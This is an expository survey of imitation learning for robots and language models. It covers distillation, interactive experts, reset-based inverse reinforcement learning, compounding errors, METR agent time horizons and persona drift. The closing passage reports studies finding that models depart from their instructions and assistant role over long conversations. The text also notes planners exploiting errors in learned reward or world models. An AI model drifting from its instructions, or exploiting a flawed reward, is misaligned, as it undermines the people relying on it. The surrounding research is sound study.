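Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that misspecification, more than compounding error, explains why querying a teacher helps language models. They first tested the realizable case. The teacher was a base model improved with reinforcement learning, and the student started from the same base model, so its class contained the teacher's policy. The student learned either by cloning (fine-tuning on the teacher's responses) or by on-policy distillation with reverse KL.

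The experiments used an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown and two sets of math problems, with models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In every case the fine-tuned student matched its teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

When the demonstrations came from outside the model family, however, fine-tuning fell well short of the teacher. The demonstrations for Countdown were reference solutions, and those for the grade-school problems of GSM8K came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The student also generalized worse to Countdown problems with larger numbers, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when the teacher was realizable.

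These experiments support the claim that fine-tuning is enough in the realizable case, but they are weaker evidence about misspecification itself. The realizable teacher started from the same weights as the student, so it was also close to the student. A distant teacher might be hard to learn from even if some setting of the student's weights could reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on earlier studies for the claim that on-policy distillation does better with an unrealizable teacher.

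### Why offline data can be uninformative even for one decision

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that has nothing to do with long tasks. They treat a whole response as a single action, so H = 1. Let π\* be the best policy in the student's class, and define

C = max over prompts x and responses y of π\*(y|x) / π⋆(y|x)

If π\* always gives a response that the teacher gives once in 1,000 times, C is 1,000. If the class contains the teacher's policy and that policy is the best in the class, C is 1. For any offline algorithm, there is a problem with a perfect teacher and a perfect policy in the student's class, yet the expected loss after n demonstrations is at least of order

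min{1, C · log|Π| / n}

In the construction, the teacher nearly always gives a correct response that the student can't produce. With probability 1/C, it gives a different correct response that the student can copy. The student learns only from these rare demonstrations. For a class of 1,024 policies and a target loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 69 demonstrations when C = 1 and 69,000 when C = 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A mathematician who skips steps in 999 of every 1,000 proofs might be such a teacher for a model that needs every step.

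The student can avoid this data requirement by sampling responses from its own starting model and querying the teacher's probability for each one. In the same construction, the amount of data needed then depends on how often the starting model gives the good response, so querying requires less data if the starting model gives that response more often than the teacher does.

### When the teacher's feedback leads to reward

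A student can do well without resembling its teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it on competition math problems. Their response lengths alone imply a total variation distance of at least 0.30 between the two models, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on how it relates to the reward, as their example with two Gaussian model classes shows. An action is a point in the plane, and it succeeds if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The teacher's actions have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction around the center (−2, 2). The student's have the same spread, but each class restricts where their center can be:

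| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed centers | horizontal coordinate must be 0 | both coordinates must be equal |
| Center with the smallest reverse KL | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Total variation from the teacher | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Success rate | 0.977 | 0.5 |

The teacher's success rate is 0.977. A student in class A can't match the teacher horizontally, but this doesn't affect the reward. In class B, moving up toward the teacher's height also means moving right, away from its horizontal position, and the policy closest to the teacher fails half the time. Class B does contain better policies, such as one centered at (2, 2), which would succeed as often as the teacher but is further from it overall.

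This example doesn't show a difference between online and offline learning, because forward and reverse KL are equal for Gaussians with the same variance. Cloning with unlimited data would therefore return the same two policies.

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a condition on the teacher's feedback. Write the feedback on a response, such as its log-probability under the teacher, as

feedback = α · reward + h + b

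where α is the strength of the link to the reward, h collects the teacher's other preferences, and b depends only on the prompt. Consider all the student policies whose average feedback is within ε of the best. The condition is that none of them scores more than δ higher on h than the reference policy, such as the best one in the class. Any such policy then loses at most

(ε + δ)/α

in reward compared with the reference. The reason is that b cancels when we compare two policies, so a policy with less reward can get nearly as much feedback only by scoring higher on h.

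The condition holds if the teacher has few preferences besides the reward, or if the student can't act on them. For example, a teacher may prefer short solutions, but this won't mislead a student that needs long ones to get anything right. In class A, the horizontal preference is harmless for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues distilled each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average score on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They estimated the bound (ε + δ)/α from 162 saved versions of the student, and it was smaller for the Skywork teacher at every ε. The estimate requires the true rewards of students that have already been trained, so it helps explain the difference but couldn't have been used to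 choose the teacher beforehand.

### Learning the expert's values instead of the expert's policy

A learner can ask for advice without trying to reproduce every choice. Suppose a driver passes 1,000 intersections where left and right are equally good, and has a fixed habit of turning left or right at each. Reproducing these habits means picking one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, but the value function is simple because both turns are equally good at every intersection.

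*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* introduces an algorithm called OVI that uses this fact. It needs a class of candidate value functions that contains the expert's value function, Q⋆, but no class that contains the expert's policy. It solves the on-policy-value game from the discussion of moment matching, one step of the task at a time:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached.
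2. Start with a policy that chooses every action equally often.
3. Find the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's.
4. Make the actions that this function rates highly more probable, and return to step 3.
5. After K repetitions, average the K policies and move on to the next step of the task.

The learner never observes a reward, and the expert supplies only actions. If the total reward is at most R, OVI comes within ε of the expert's return after a number of queries of order

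H⁵ R⁴ log(A) · log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

apart from further logarithmic factors, where 𝒬 is the class of value functions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear, and neither does the number of states. But the bound is large. For H = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is a billion before the logarithms. A variant reduces the queries to order H³R²/ε², or 100,000 in this example, though it still needs about a billion practice runs.

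In general, offline learners can't take advantage of a simple value function. The paper constructs two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, in which any offline algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Suppose an expert always turns left, although turning right would be just as good for someone who knows the way from there. Both turns have the same value, so a learner that relies on the value function turns right half the time and reaches a street that no demonstration covers. Algorithms that derive their policy from values in this way can lose at least a quarter of a point in expectation, however many demonstrations they have. An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do on that street.

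In the experiments, the experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning on four standard control tasks. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories, and interactive methods had 10 rounds of labels. Results were averaged over 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the network shrank. OVI performed best at every size and still did well with 2 units per layer. An offline method based on values also deteriorated faster than OVI in most cases, so neither queries nor value functions were enough on their own.

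The tested version of OVI used one policy for all steps, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the tasks were small, with simple rewards. The theory also requires the function class to contain the expert's value function exactly, and the effect of misspecifying that function remains an open question. In a separate synthetic task, OVI quickly matched the expert's return while the total variation between their trajectories stayed constant, so it is suited to matching a human's performance but not to reproducing the human's behavior.

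### When the expert is a person

Most of these experiments used a program or a trained network as the expert, which can label any number of states. The racing game needed only about 15,000 labels from a person, or 50 minutes of steering at 5 labels per second. Longer tasks and larger models can need far more. A new model also makes new mistakes and reaches new states, which old labels may not cover.

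The learner also needs somewhere it can safely make mistakes. The game put the vehicle back in the middle of the track after each fall, but a real car can't practice this way. Li and Zhang mention variants in which the human can intervene or the learner can hand over control, mainly to keep training safe.

All the bounds assume that π⋆ is defined in every state, including states that no person would reach. Someone asked to continue a garbled paragraph might repair it, start again or carry on in the same style, and none of these necessarily reflects how they normally write. Labeling a recorded drive also differs from driving, because the car doesn't respond to the person's corrections.

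DAgger and OVI can work with a human expert because they need only the expert's actions. Zhang and colleagues get around their offline lower bound by using the teacher's probabilities, which a person can't supply, so the bound still applies to human demonstrators. But people can reduce C by demonstrating the task in a way the model can copy, for example by writing out proof steps they would normally skip.

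## Can local search from the human's states limit the damage?

A learner can also find out which of its mistakes are harmful without asking a person, by practicing in the environment and scoring itself with a reward learned from the demonstrations, as in the moment-matching game. But it may struggle to find any reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of A^H interactions with the environment, where A is the number of actions, because in the worst tasks only one sequence of actions earns a reward.

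Because the demonstrations record the states the human reached, the learner can start its practice runs from those states, partway through the task, and look for good actions from there. The distribution of starting states is called the reset distribution. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) used such resets to handle rare rewards in very long tasks. Its method assumes that the learner can restart from any chosen state, which is true in a simulator.

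### Searching backward from the last step

Swamy and colleagues' first algorithm learns a separate rule for each step, starting with the last one. For step h, it works as follows:

1. Put the learner in a state that the human reached at step h.
2. Let it take a random action and then follow the rules already learned for the later steps.
3. After many such runs, choose the rule for step h that comes closest to the human's total reward, under whichever candidate reward separates the two most.
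4. Move back to step h − 1.

With two actions, 100 steps and an allowed error of 0.1 at each stage, the search takes on the order of 4 × 10¹⁰ interactions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Trying every sequence of actions would take about 10³⁰.

Because the learner plays out the rest of the task, it can tell harmful disagreements with the human from harmless ones. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of three rows, where the human always stays in the middle row and each step in the top two rows earns a point. Suppose the task has 100 steps, and the learner moves down 10% of the time at step 2 and goes straight at every later step. Cloning picks "go straight" for step 1, as the human did, so 10% of runs end up in the bottom row and the average loss is about 10 points. Backward search picks "go up" for step 1, which copies the human less closely but loses no points, because a slip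 at step 2 then only returns the learner to the middle row.

In the worst case, local search from the human's states does no better than cloning. If ε is the average error on the human's states, the loss can still be of order εH², because one early mistake can take the learner to states where it never practiced choosing an action.

The practical algorithm, FILTER, trains one policy for all steps and mixes two kinds of practice. With probability α a run starts from a human state, and otherwise it starts at the beginning of the task. One of the policies it produces loses at most

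min(εH², ε_RL · H)

where ε_RL is the average gap per step in runs from the beginning. For 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and ε_RL = 0.02, the two bounds are 10 and 2. Human resets make ε small quickly and ordinary starts reduce ε_RL, but Swamy and colleagues could not prove that training on the mixture makes either one small.

The FILTER experiments used five simulated control tasks, with 25 demonstrations from trained networks and 10 random seeds. In the locomotion tasks, some of the learner's actions were replaced with random ones to make cloning harder. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies much faster than the same method without resets, and it also beat cloning. For walking and running, starting about half the runs from human states (α = 0.5) worked better than starting all of them there (α = 1). Starting every run from a human state worked best for steering a four-legged "ant"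 through a maze, where exploration is harder.

### GUITAR and policy completeness

The analysis of FILTER assumes that the policy class contains the human's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues dropped this assumption and allowed any reset distribution in an algorithm called GUITAR. Each round has two parts:

- The reward update moves the learned reward a small step toward one that scores the human above the learner. Small steps keep the reward from swinging back and forth between rounds.
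- The policy update runs a backward search under the current reward, starting from states in the reset distribution.

Because of Jia and colleagues' lower bound, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues need a condition on the policy class, which they call reward-agnostic policy completeness. This condition concerns how much the learner could improve its current policy by changing one action.

The advantage A_r^π(s,a) is the extra total reward, under reward r, from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The completeness error for π and r is

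E[max over a of A_r^π(s,a)] − max over π′ in Π of E[A_r^π(s,a′)]

where both averages are over the human's states s, and a′ is the action that π′ takes. The first term is the improvement available to a learner that can pick the best action in every state. The second is the improvement available within the policy class. The reward-agnostic error, ε_Π, is the largest value of this difference over all policies π in Π and all rewards r in the class of candidate rewards, ℛ.

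A class can have a small ε_Π without containing the human's policy. If a robot can only turn right where the human turns left, but both turns are equally good under every candidate reward, the mismatch adds nothing to ε_Π. A class that contains only the human's policy has no approximation error, but its ε_Π is still positive if the human could have done better under some candidate reward.

### The bound and its assumption

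With unlimited demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

J(π⋆) − J(π̄) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|ℛ|/n)

where π̄ picks one of the n learned policies at random for each run, and ε is the accuracy of the backward search. The table gives the three terms for a task with 100 steps, ε_Π = 0.02, ε = 0.0001, 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds:

| Term | Name | What reduces it | Points lost, at most |
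|---|---|---|---|
| Hε_Π | misspecification error | a more flexible policy class | 2 |
| H²ε | policy optimization error | more practice | 1 |
| H√(ln\|ℛ\|/n) | reward regret | more reward updates | 2.6 |

Only the first term, Hε_Π, is permanent. It can grow quadratically with the horizon, because ε_Π can itself be as large as H. Linear growth requires assuming that ε_Π stays below some constant as tasks get longer, in which case Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call the class approximately complete. Even a constant of 1 is too large to be useful, because Hε_Π is then H, the most that any learner can lose.

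Suppose a task has only one route, and every policy in the class takes the wrong action in one of every 10,000 human states and earns nothing afterward. Such a mistake loses about half the task's reward on average, so ε_Π is at least about 0.005 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 1,000. The misspecification term is then at least about 0.5 points in the short task and 50 in the long one. The learner does lose about that much, so local search can't prevent quadratic growth here. Local search helps when the class has a nearly equivalent action wherever it can't copy the human, or when the learner can take a safer route earlier.

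### Do all offline methods compound errors?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues write that GUITAR avoids the compounding errors that "all offline algorithms like behavioral cloning suffer from". They measure misspecification differently from Rohatgi and colleagues, so this claim doesn't necessarily contradict the latter's result that the ρ-estimator, which is offline, has a constant approximation ratio. That ratio multiplies the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole trajectories, which usually grows with the horizon already and counts harmless and disastrous departures from the human equally. GUITAR's completeness error measures the reward that the policy class can't obtain at single steps.

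A class of two policies shows how both results can hold. Each policy matches the human in 99% of runs. In the remaining 1%, the first takes a detour and loses 1 point, while the second immediately drives off a cliff and loses all 100. Both have a squared Hellinger distance of 0.02 from the human, so choosing either is consistent with a constant ratio. But the first loses 0.01 points on average and the second loses 1 point. An offline learner that doesn't know where the wrong turns lead can't tell which policy is better, but a learner that practices from the states just before those turns soon sees that the second policy's mistake is far worse.

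The word "all" is also too strong for a learner that knows the environment's transition probabilities. The same paper introduces STILE, which needs only these probabilities and the demonstrations. For every pair of policies, STILE finds the function of states and actions whose average differs most between them. It then returns the policy whose averages on all these functions are closest to the human's. In tasks without a fixed end, where each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, its loss is at most

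(3/(1−γ)) · min over π in Π of ‖d^π − d^⋆‖₁ + estimation error

where d^π and d^⋆ are the distributions of states and actions that π and the human visit, and ‖·‖₁ is twice the total variation. The factor 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon, so the bound is linear in it. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the first term is 3. The distance already includes the consequences of mistakes, since a policy that falls off a cliff visits very different states from the human. Like the ρ-estimator, STILE is impractical for neural networks.

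### When the human's states are the wrong place to start

Practice from a human state is useful only if the learner can get there by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. Starting near the rim might teach it to put the ball in the hoop, but if it can't jump that high, it should learn a layup instead. The learner may also be able to reach a human state but not continue from it. For example, a robot might match a person's running speed but be unable to avoid obstacles at that speed.

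The backward search performs comparably to the policies in the class whose usual states the reset distribution covers. In theory, the best states to reset to are therefore those visited by π\*, the policy in the class with the smallest worst-case reward gap from the human. π\* is unknown in advance, but a weaker policy that the learner can imitate may visit similar states. These states can come from recordings of the same robot doing the task badly, or of people playing with it by remote control. GUITAR adds them to the reset distribution and still learns the reward only from the human.

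The formal case for adding them is narrower than this intuition. Suppose there are N state-action pairs from the human and M from the weaker policy. Let C_B be the largest ratio between how often π\* and the weaker policy visit the same state, and let C = ln(|Π||ℛ|/δ). Comparing the two cases in the finite-data bound, the extra states help if

C_B · (1 + √(C/(N+M))) < 1 + √(C/N)

For a million policies, 1,000 rewards, δ = 0.05 and M = 100,000, this requires C_B below about 1.66 when N = 50, and below about 1.03 when N = 10,000. C_B is never less than 1, so with plenty of human data the weaker policy would have to visit states almost exactly as often as π\* does. The proof is only a sketch. It also leaves an extra error term for the distance between the human's states and those of π\*, which more data from the weaker policy can't remove.

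### Mazes with a blocked path and robots with altered bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with four baselines. Two were clones, one trained on the expert's data and the other on that data plus the extra data. The other two were FILTER and MM, which is the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning but always resets to the beginning of the task. The three interactive methods, GUITAR, FILTER and MM, used the same expert data and settings and differed only in their resets. All the experts were trained networks.

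In the first maze, the expert reached the goal through the upper hallway, but a barrier forced the learner to use the lower one. The expert could earn 1.0 and the learner at most 0.9. Over 10 seeds, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. FILTER practiced in the upper hallway, which the learner could never enter.

In the second maze, the learner's runs ended after 50 steps, so they couldn't reach the second half of the expert's path. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER over 5 seeds, but by a smaller margin.

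A third experiment changed the bodies of a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid. The humanoid's right thigh, for example, was 50% larger, and its left knee had a different range of motion. FILTER couldn't run because the new bodies can't take on the expert's exact poses. GUITAR learned faster than MM over 5 seeds, and the clones did poorly.

These runs strongly favor GUITAR because its extra data came from the best policy in the learner's model class. In the blocked maze, this meant that practice started at points along the solution. The experiments show that such states are good places to start, but not that a learner can find them without already knowing the solution. They also lack a natural baseline, a clone trained only on the extra data. Since the policy that produced this data is in the class, such a clone might have solved the tasks without any practice.

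Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested weaker data separately. They gave the learner less than one full expert run, plus data from the expert with 5% or 25% of its actions replaced by random ones. Resets improved learning when a policy cloned from the reset data performed well, but made no visible difference for the humanoid, where the cloned policy performed poorly. The learner had the same body as the expert in these tests, so the results don't show how weaker data affects learning under misspecification.

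Covering all the states of a good policy isn't always necessary. In a larger maze, starting only from the shorter demonstrations, which stay closer to the goal, worked as well as starting from all of them. Starting only from the longer ones failed.

### Practice without a resettable simulator

FILTER and GUITAR need to place the learner in a chosen state, which is usually impossible with a real robot. One substitute is to let a clone act for a random number of steps before the learner takes over, though this works only as well as the clone does. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used this substitute in their tests with weaker data.

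*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers two other substitutes. Both rely on the fact that the learner only needs to do as well as the human on average over the learned rewards it faces, rather than find the best policy for each one. HyPE trains on a mixture of the human's data and the learner's own, without resets. HyPER uses such a mixture to learn a model of how the environment responds, and performs the resets inside that model.

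In a large ant maze, earlier interactive methods, including FILTER with resets alone, earned no reward. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's earlier success there had also relied on training with the human's actions. HyPE made some progress but did worse than behavior cloning. HyPER beat behavior cloning without any resets in the real environment.

Errors in the learned model can compound in HyPER. HyPER's bound includes the term 2√ε_M · H², where ε_M is the model's average error and H is the number of steps. For 100 steps and an error of 0.0001, this term is 200, the largest possible loss when rewards range from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues tested a model-based method on a small grid, where they made the model wrong in randomly chosen states. The method still performed well when the model was wrong in few states, and got worse as that number rose.

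Ren and colleagues assume that the class contains the human's policy. They conjecture that their methods tolerate misspecification, but leave the question open.

### Searching while the task is under way

Later methods keep the search running after training. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start with a cloned diffusion policy for a robot arm, then use practice runs to train a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a reward model, which scores how much a situation resembles the human's runs. At each step, their system SAILOR does the following:

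1. The clone proposes a plan of eight actions.
2. SAILOR samples 256 small changes to this plan and predicts where each would lead.
3. It shifts the sampling toward the changes that score best, and repeats the search.
4. It executes the first action of the corrected plan and starts again.

The combined policy can take actions that the clone never would, so the search effectively enlarges the policy class. SAILOR also periodically trains the clone on the search's corrections.

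On 12 simulated manipulation tasks with three seeds, SAILOR beat diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policies 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap, and in one test they stopped improving after about 100 demonstrations. This suggests that more demonstrations alone wouldn't have fixed their errors. However, SAILOR also had practice runs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of search from that of additional experience.

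Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, leave the original policy unchanged and search only when a monitor estimates that it has stopped making progress. A planner then takes over for a few actions and steers toward states from which that particular policy can finish the task. This addresses the follow-through problem because the planner's target depends on what the policy can do, not on where a human would be. The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5% across ten simulated tasks with shifted starting positions, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot arm. The method goes beyond imitation, since it needs 200 practice runs per simulated task, each labeled as a success or a failure.

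Search can't help after an irreversible mistake. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that policy completeness ignores the ability to recover, because it measures errors only on states from the reset distribution. They also question whether the human's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty for a learner that can't act like the human. A planner that looks ahead might avoid a cliff, but only if its world model predicts the fall.

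### From copying to optimizing

A learner trained this way optimizes a learned reward instead of reproducing the human's actions, and its guarantee covers only the rewards in ℛ. In the blocked maze, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let the reward depend only on the ant's horizontal position. If it had also depended on the vertical position, it could have penalized the learner for taking the lower hallway, which was its only way to the goal. The designers had to decide that the choice of hallway didn't matter, because the expert always took the upper one and so the demonstrations couldn't show whether it did.

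A search can also exploit errors in the learned models it relies on. Jain and colleagues tested for this by raising the number of sampled plans from 256 to 2,048, and success didn't drop. That is reassuring for their tasks, where the search makes small changes to a cloned plan and practice keeps correcting the reward model. Crosby and colleagues report that their planner can exploit errors in its world model. They sample actions close to the original policy's and similar to those in its recorded runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Staying close also limits how far the search can move away from the original policy's mistakes.

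## How do errors accumulate on long tasks in practice?

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same independent chance, e, of an error that ruins the whole attempt. The chance of finishing H steps is then (1−e)^H. Finishing 1,000 steps half the time requires an error rate of at most about 0.07% per step, and finishing them 99% of the time requires at most about 0.001%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. A model that gets each step right with probability p can finish tasks of up to

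H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps with success rate s. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point on a single step makes the task ten times longer. If no policy in the model class has a fatal error rate below 0.1%, 693 steps is the limit however much data there is.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the following calculation to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his slide. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". With e = 0.1%, the probability of a correct answer is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

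*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra behind exponential compounding but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and irreversible. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that independence is unlikely because a transformer reads its own earlier output at every step. It also cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a sequence. Dependence can help a great deal, because errors that cluster in a few runs don't affect the others.

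Recovery matters even more on long tasks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of leaving a good path at each step and, once off it, a 10% chance of returning at each step. It will be off the path about 1% of the time, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. If it could never return, 63% of its runs would be off the path after 1,000 steps.

A cloned model can learn some recovery from the corrections in its data, such as a writer retracting a claim, but it learns little about recovering from mistakes that people don't make. How fast errors accumulate therefore depends on the model and the task, and has to be measured.

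### Exposure bias in generated text

Language researchers call the mismatch between training a model on human text and having it generate from its own text exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured how much error this adds in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue to a length of up to 512 tokens.

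Let ε be the model's average forward KL per token from a reference policy, measured on the reference's text. Let R be the same KL summed over l tokens of the model's own text. Without accumulation, R would equal lε, so the excess error is (R − lε)/(lε). It depended on how the model chose its tokens:

| Method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
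| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically. However, an excess of 61% puts the total at only 1.6 times lε, while the quadratic upper bound would allow several hundred times lε. The first row also overstates the effect of cloning, because always taking the most probable token replaces the trained policy with a different one.

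The reference policy was another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and its predictions after garbled text may differ from what a person would write. Two papers on distillation, *DistillLens* (2026) and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), still use this measure with a teacher network as the reference. An earlier study that Arora and colleagues cite found that language models can recover from their own errors, so researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias matters.

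The usual test score, log-loss on human text, doesn't detect this accumulation. It had a correlation of 0.9997 with the model's per-token error on human text, but only 0.40 with the model's per-token error on text it generated.

### Instability that appears only in long runs

Two models with almost the same loss can also behave very differently over a long run. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a trained network that controls a simulated walking robot. They made the problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert and a model class that contained the expert's policy.

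The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the reward over a 1,000-step run swung wildly, even between consecutive updates. The swings persisted with fresh demonstrations at every update, with larger networks, and with standard regularization. Averaging the network's weights over many updates removed most of them. The cause was therefore the randomness of individual training updates, which is an optimization error. When a walker is close to losing its balance, a tiny change in the network's weights can determine whether it falls.

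Block and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a 270-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Neighboring versions of the model continued the same opening differently. In one continuation, two characters fought over a ball, and in another, a frog brought it back from a pit. The difference isn't necessarily an error, since two people would also continue the story differently.

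A cloned policy's failure on a long task does not prove that the human's policy lies outside the model class, because better training on the same data may eliminate the failure.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make later errors more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

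Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an even chance of reaching turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though a turn still counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to a total that was already wrong.

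To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100:

- When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start for smaller models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect.
- As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including for the largest models.

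Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from predicting the most likely continuation of a text. A calculation shows how this could happen in a good imitator. Suppose 99% of writers make an error at 0.1% of steps and the other 1% do so at 20% of steps. Before any errors, the chance of an error at the next step is 0.3%. After a single error, the writer is probably from the careless 1%, and the chance rises to 13%. This is the right prediction for human text. But if the first error came from the model's own limitations, it isn't evidence of a careless writer, and the model now imitates one anyway.

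Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which may favor succeeding at the task over continuing the text as it stands. Their context also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have weakened the influence of past turns. Deleting the history helped other models too, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

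Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one turn. At 80% accuracy or better, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. These models are from 2025, so the figures don't reflect today's limits.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more realistic measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agents attempt software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

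Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant hazard, or chance of failing per minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed at 25% of 20-hour tasks and 99% of tasks that take about 9 minutes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the curve exp(−(t/λ)^k), where t is the task length and λ sets the scale. A value of k below 1 means that the hazard declines as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon:

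| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% |
| Success at four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 10 hours | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's curve fits about as well but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain.

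*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't establish that the hazard declines within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. Almost all the successes on long tasks then come from the easier half. The combined curve looks as though the hazard falls from 5.5% to about 1% over the first hour, even though it is constant within every task. A rising hazard within each task can produce the same curve.

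Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, the probability that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the probability that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the first probability is higher, the hazard rises within the task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise for the five leading models. In the newer release, it appeared to rise for three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, it appeared to rise for none of ten models. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that separate attempts are independent.

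Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but a rising hazard could also mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. To separate the two explanations, Zhao recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

### Completing a task and behaving like a person

Sinha's and METR's tests measure whether a model completes a task, not whether it acts as a person would. Distilled models scored well without closely imitating their teachers. Close imitation doesn't guarantee a good score either, since a perfect imitation of someone who fails at half of all 10-hour tasks would also fail at half of them.

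This difference matters for today's agents because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. The long horizons show that a model can act for a long time without its errors ruining the task, but they are weak evidence of how closely it still follows a human policy. If reinforcement learning removes self-conditioning by making a model less likely to continue the pattern of its earlier text, it improves task completion partly by moving the model away from imitation.

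### Do simulated people drift?

Studies of simulated people address fidelity more directly, though some test only whether a model keeps up an assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding that models depart significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to their usual assistant role when coding but moved far from it when discussing therapy or philosophy. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions too, though the transcripts came from other models.

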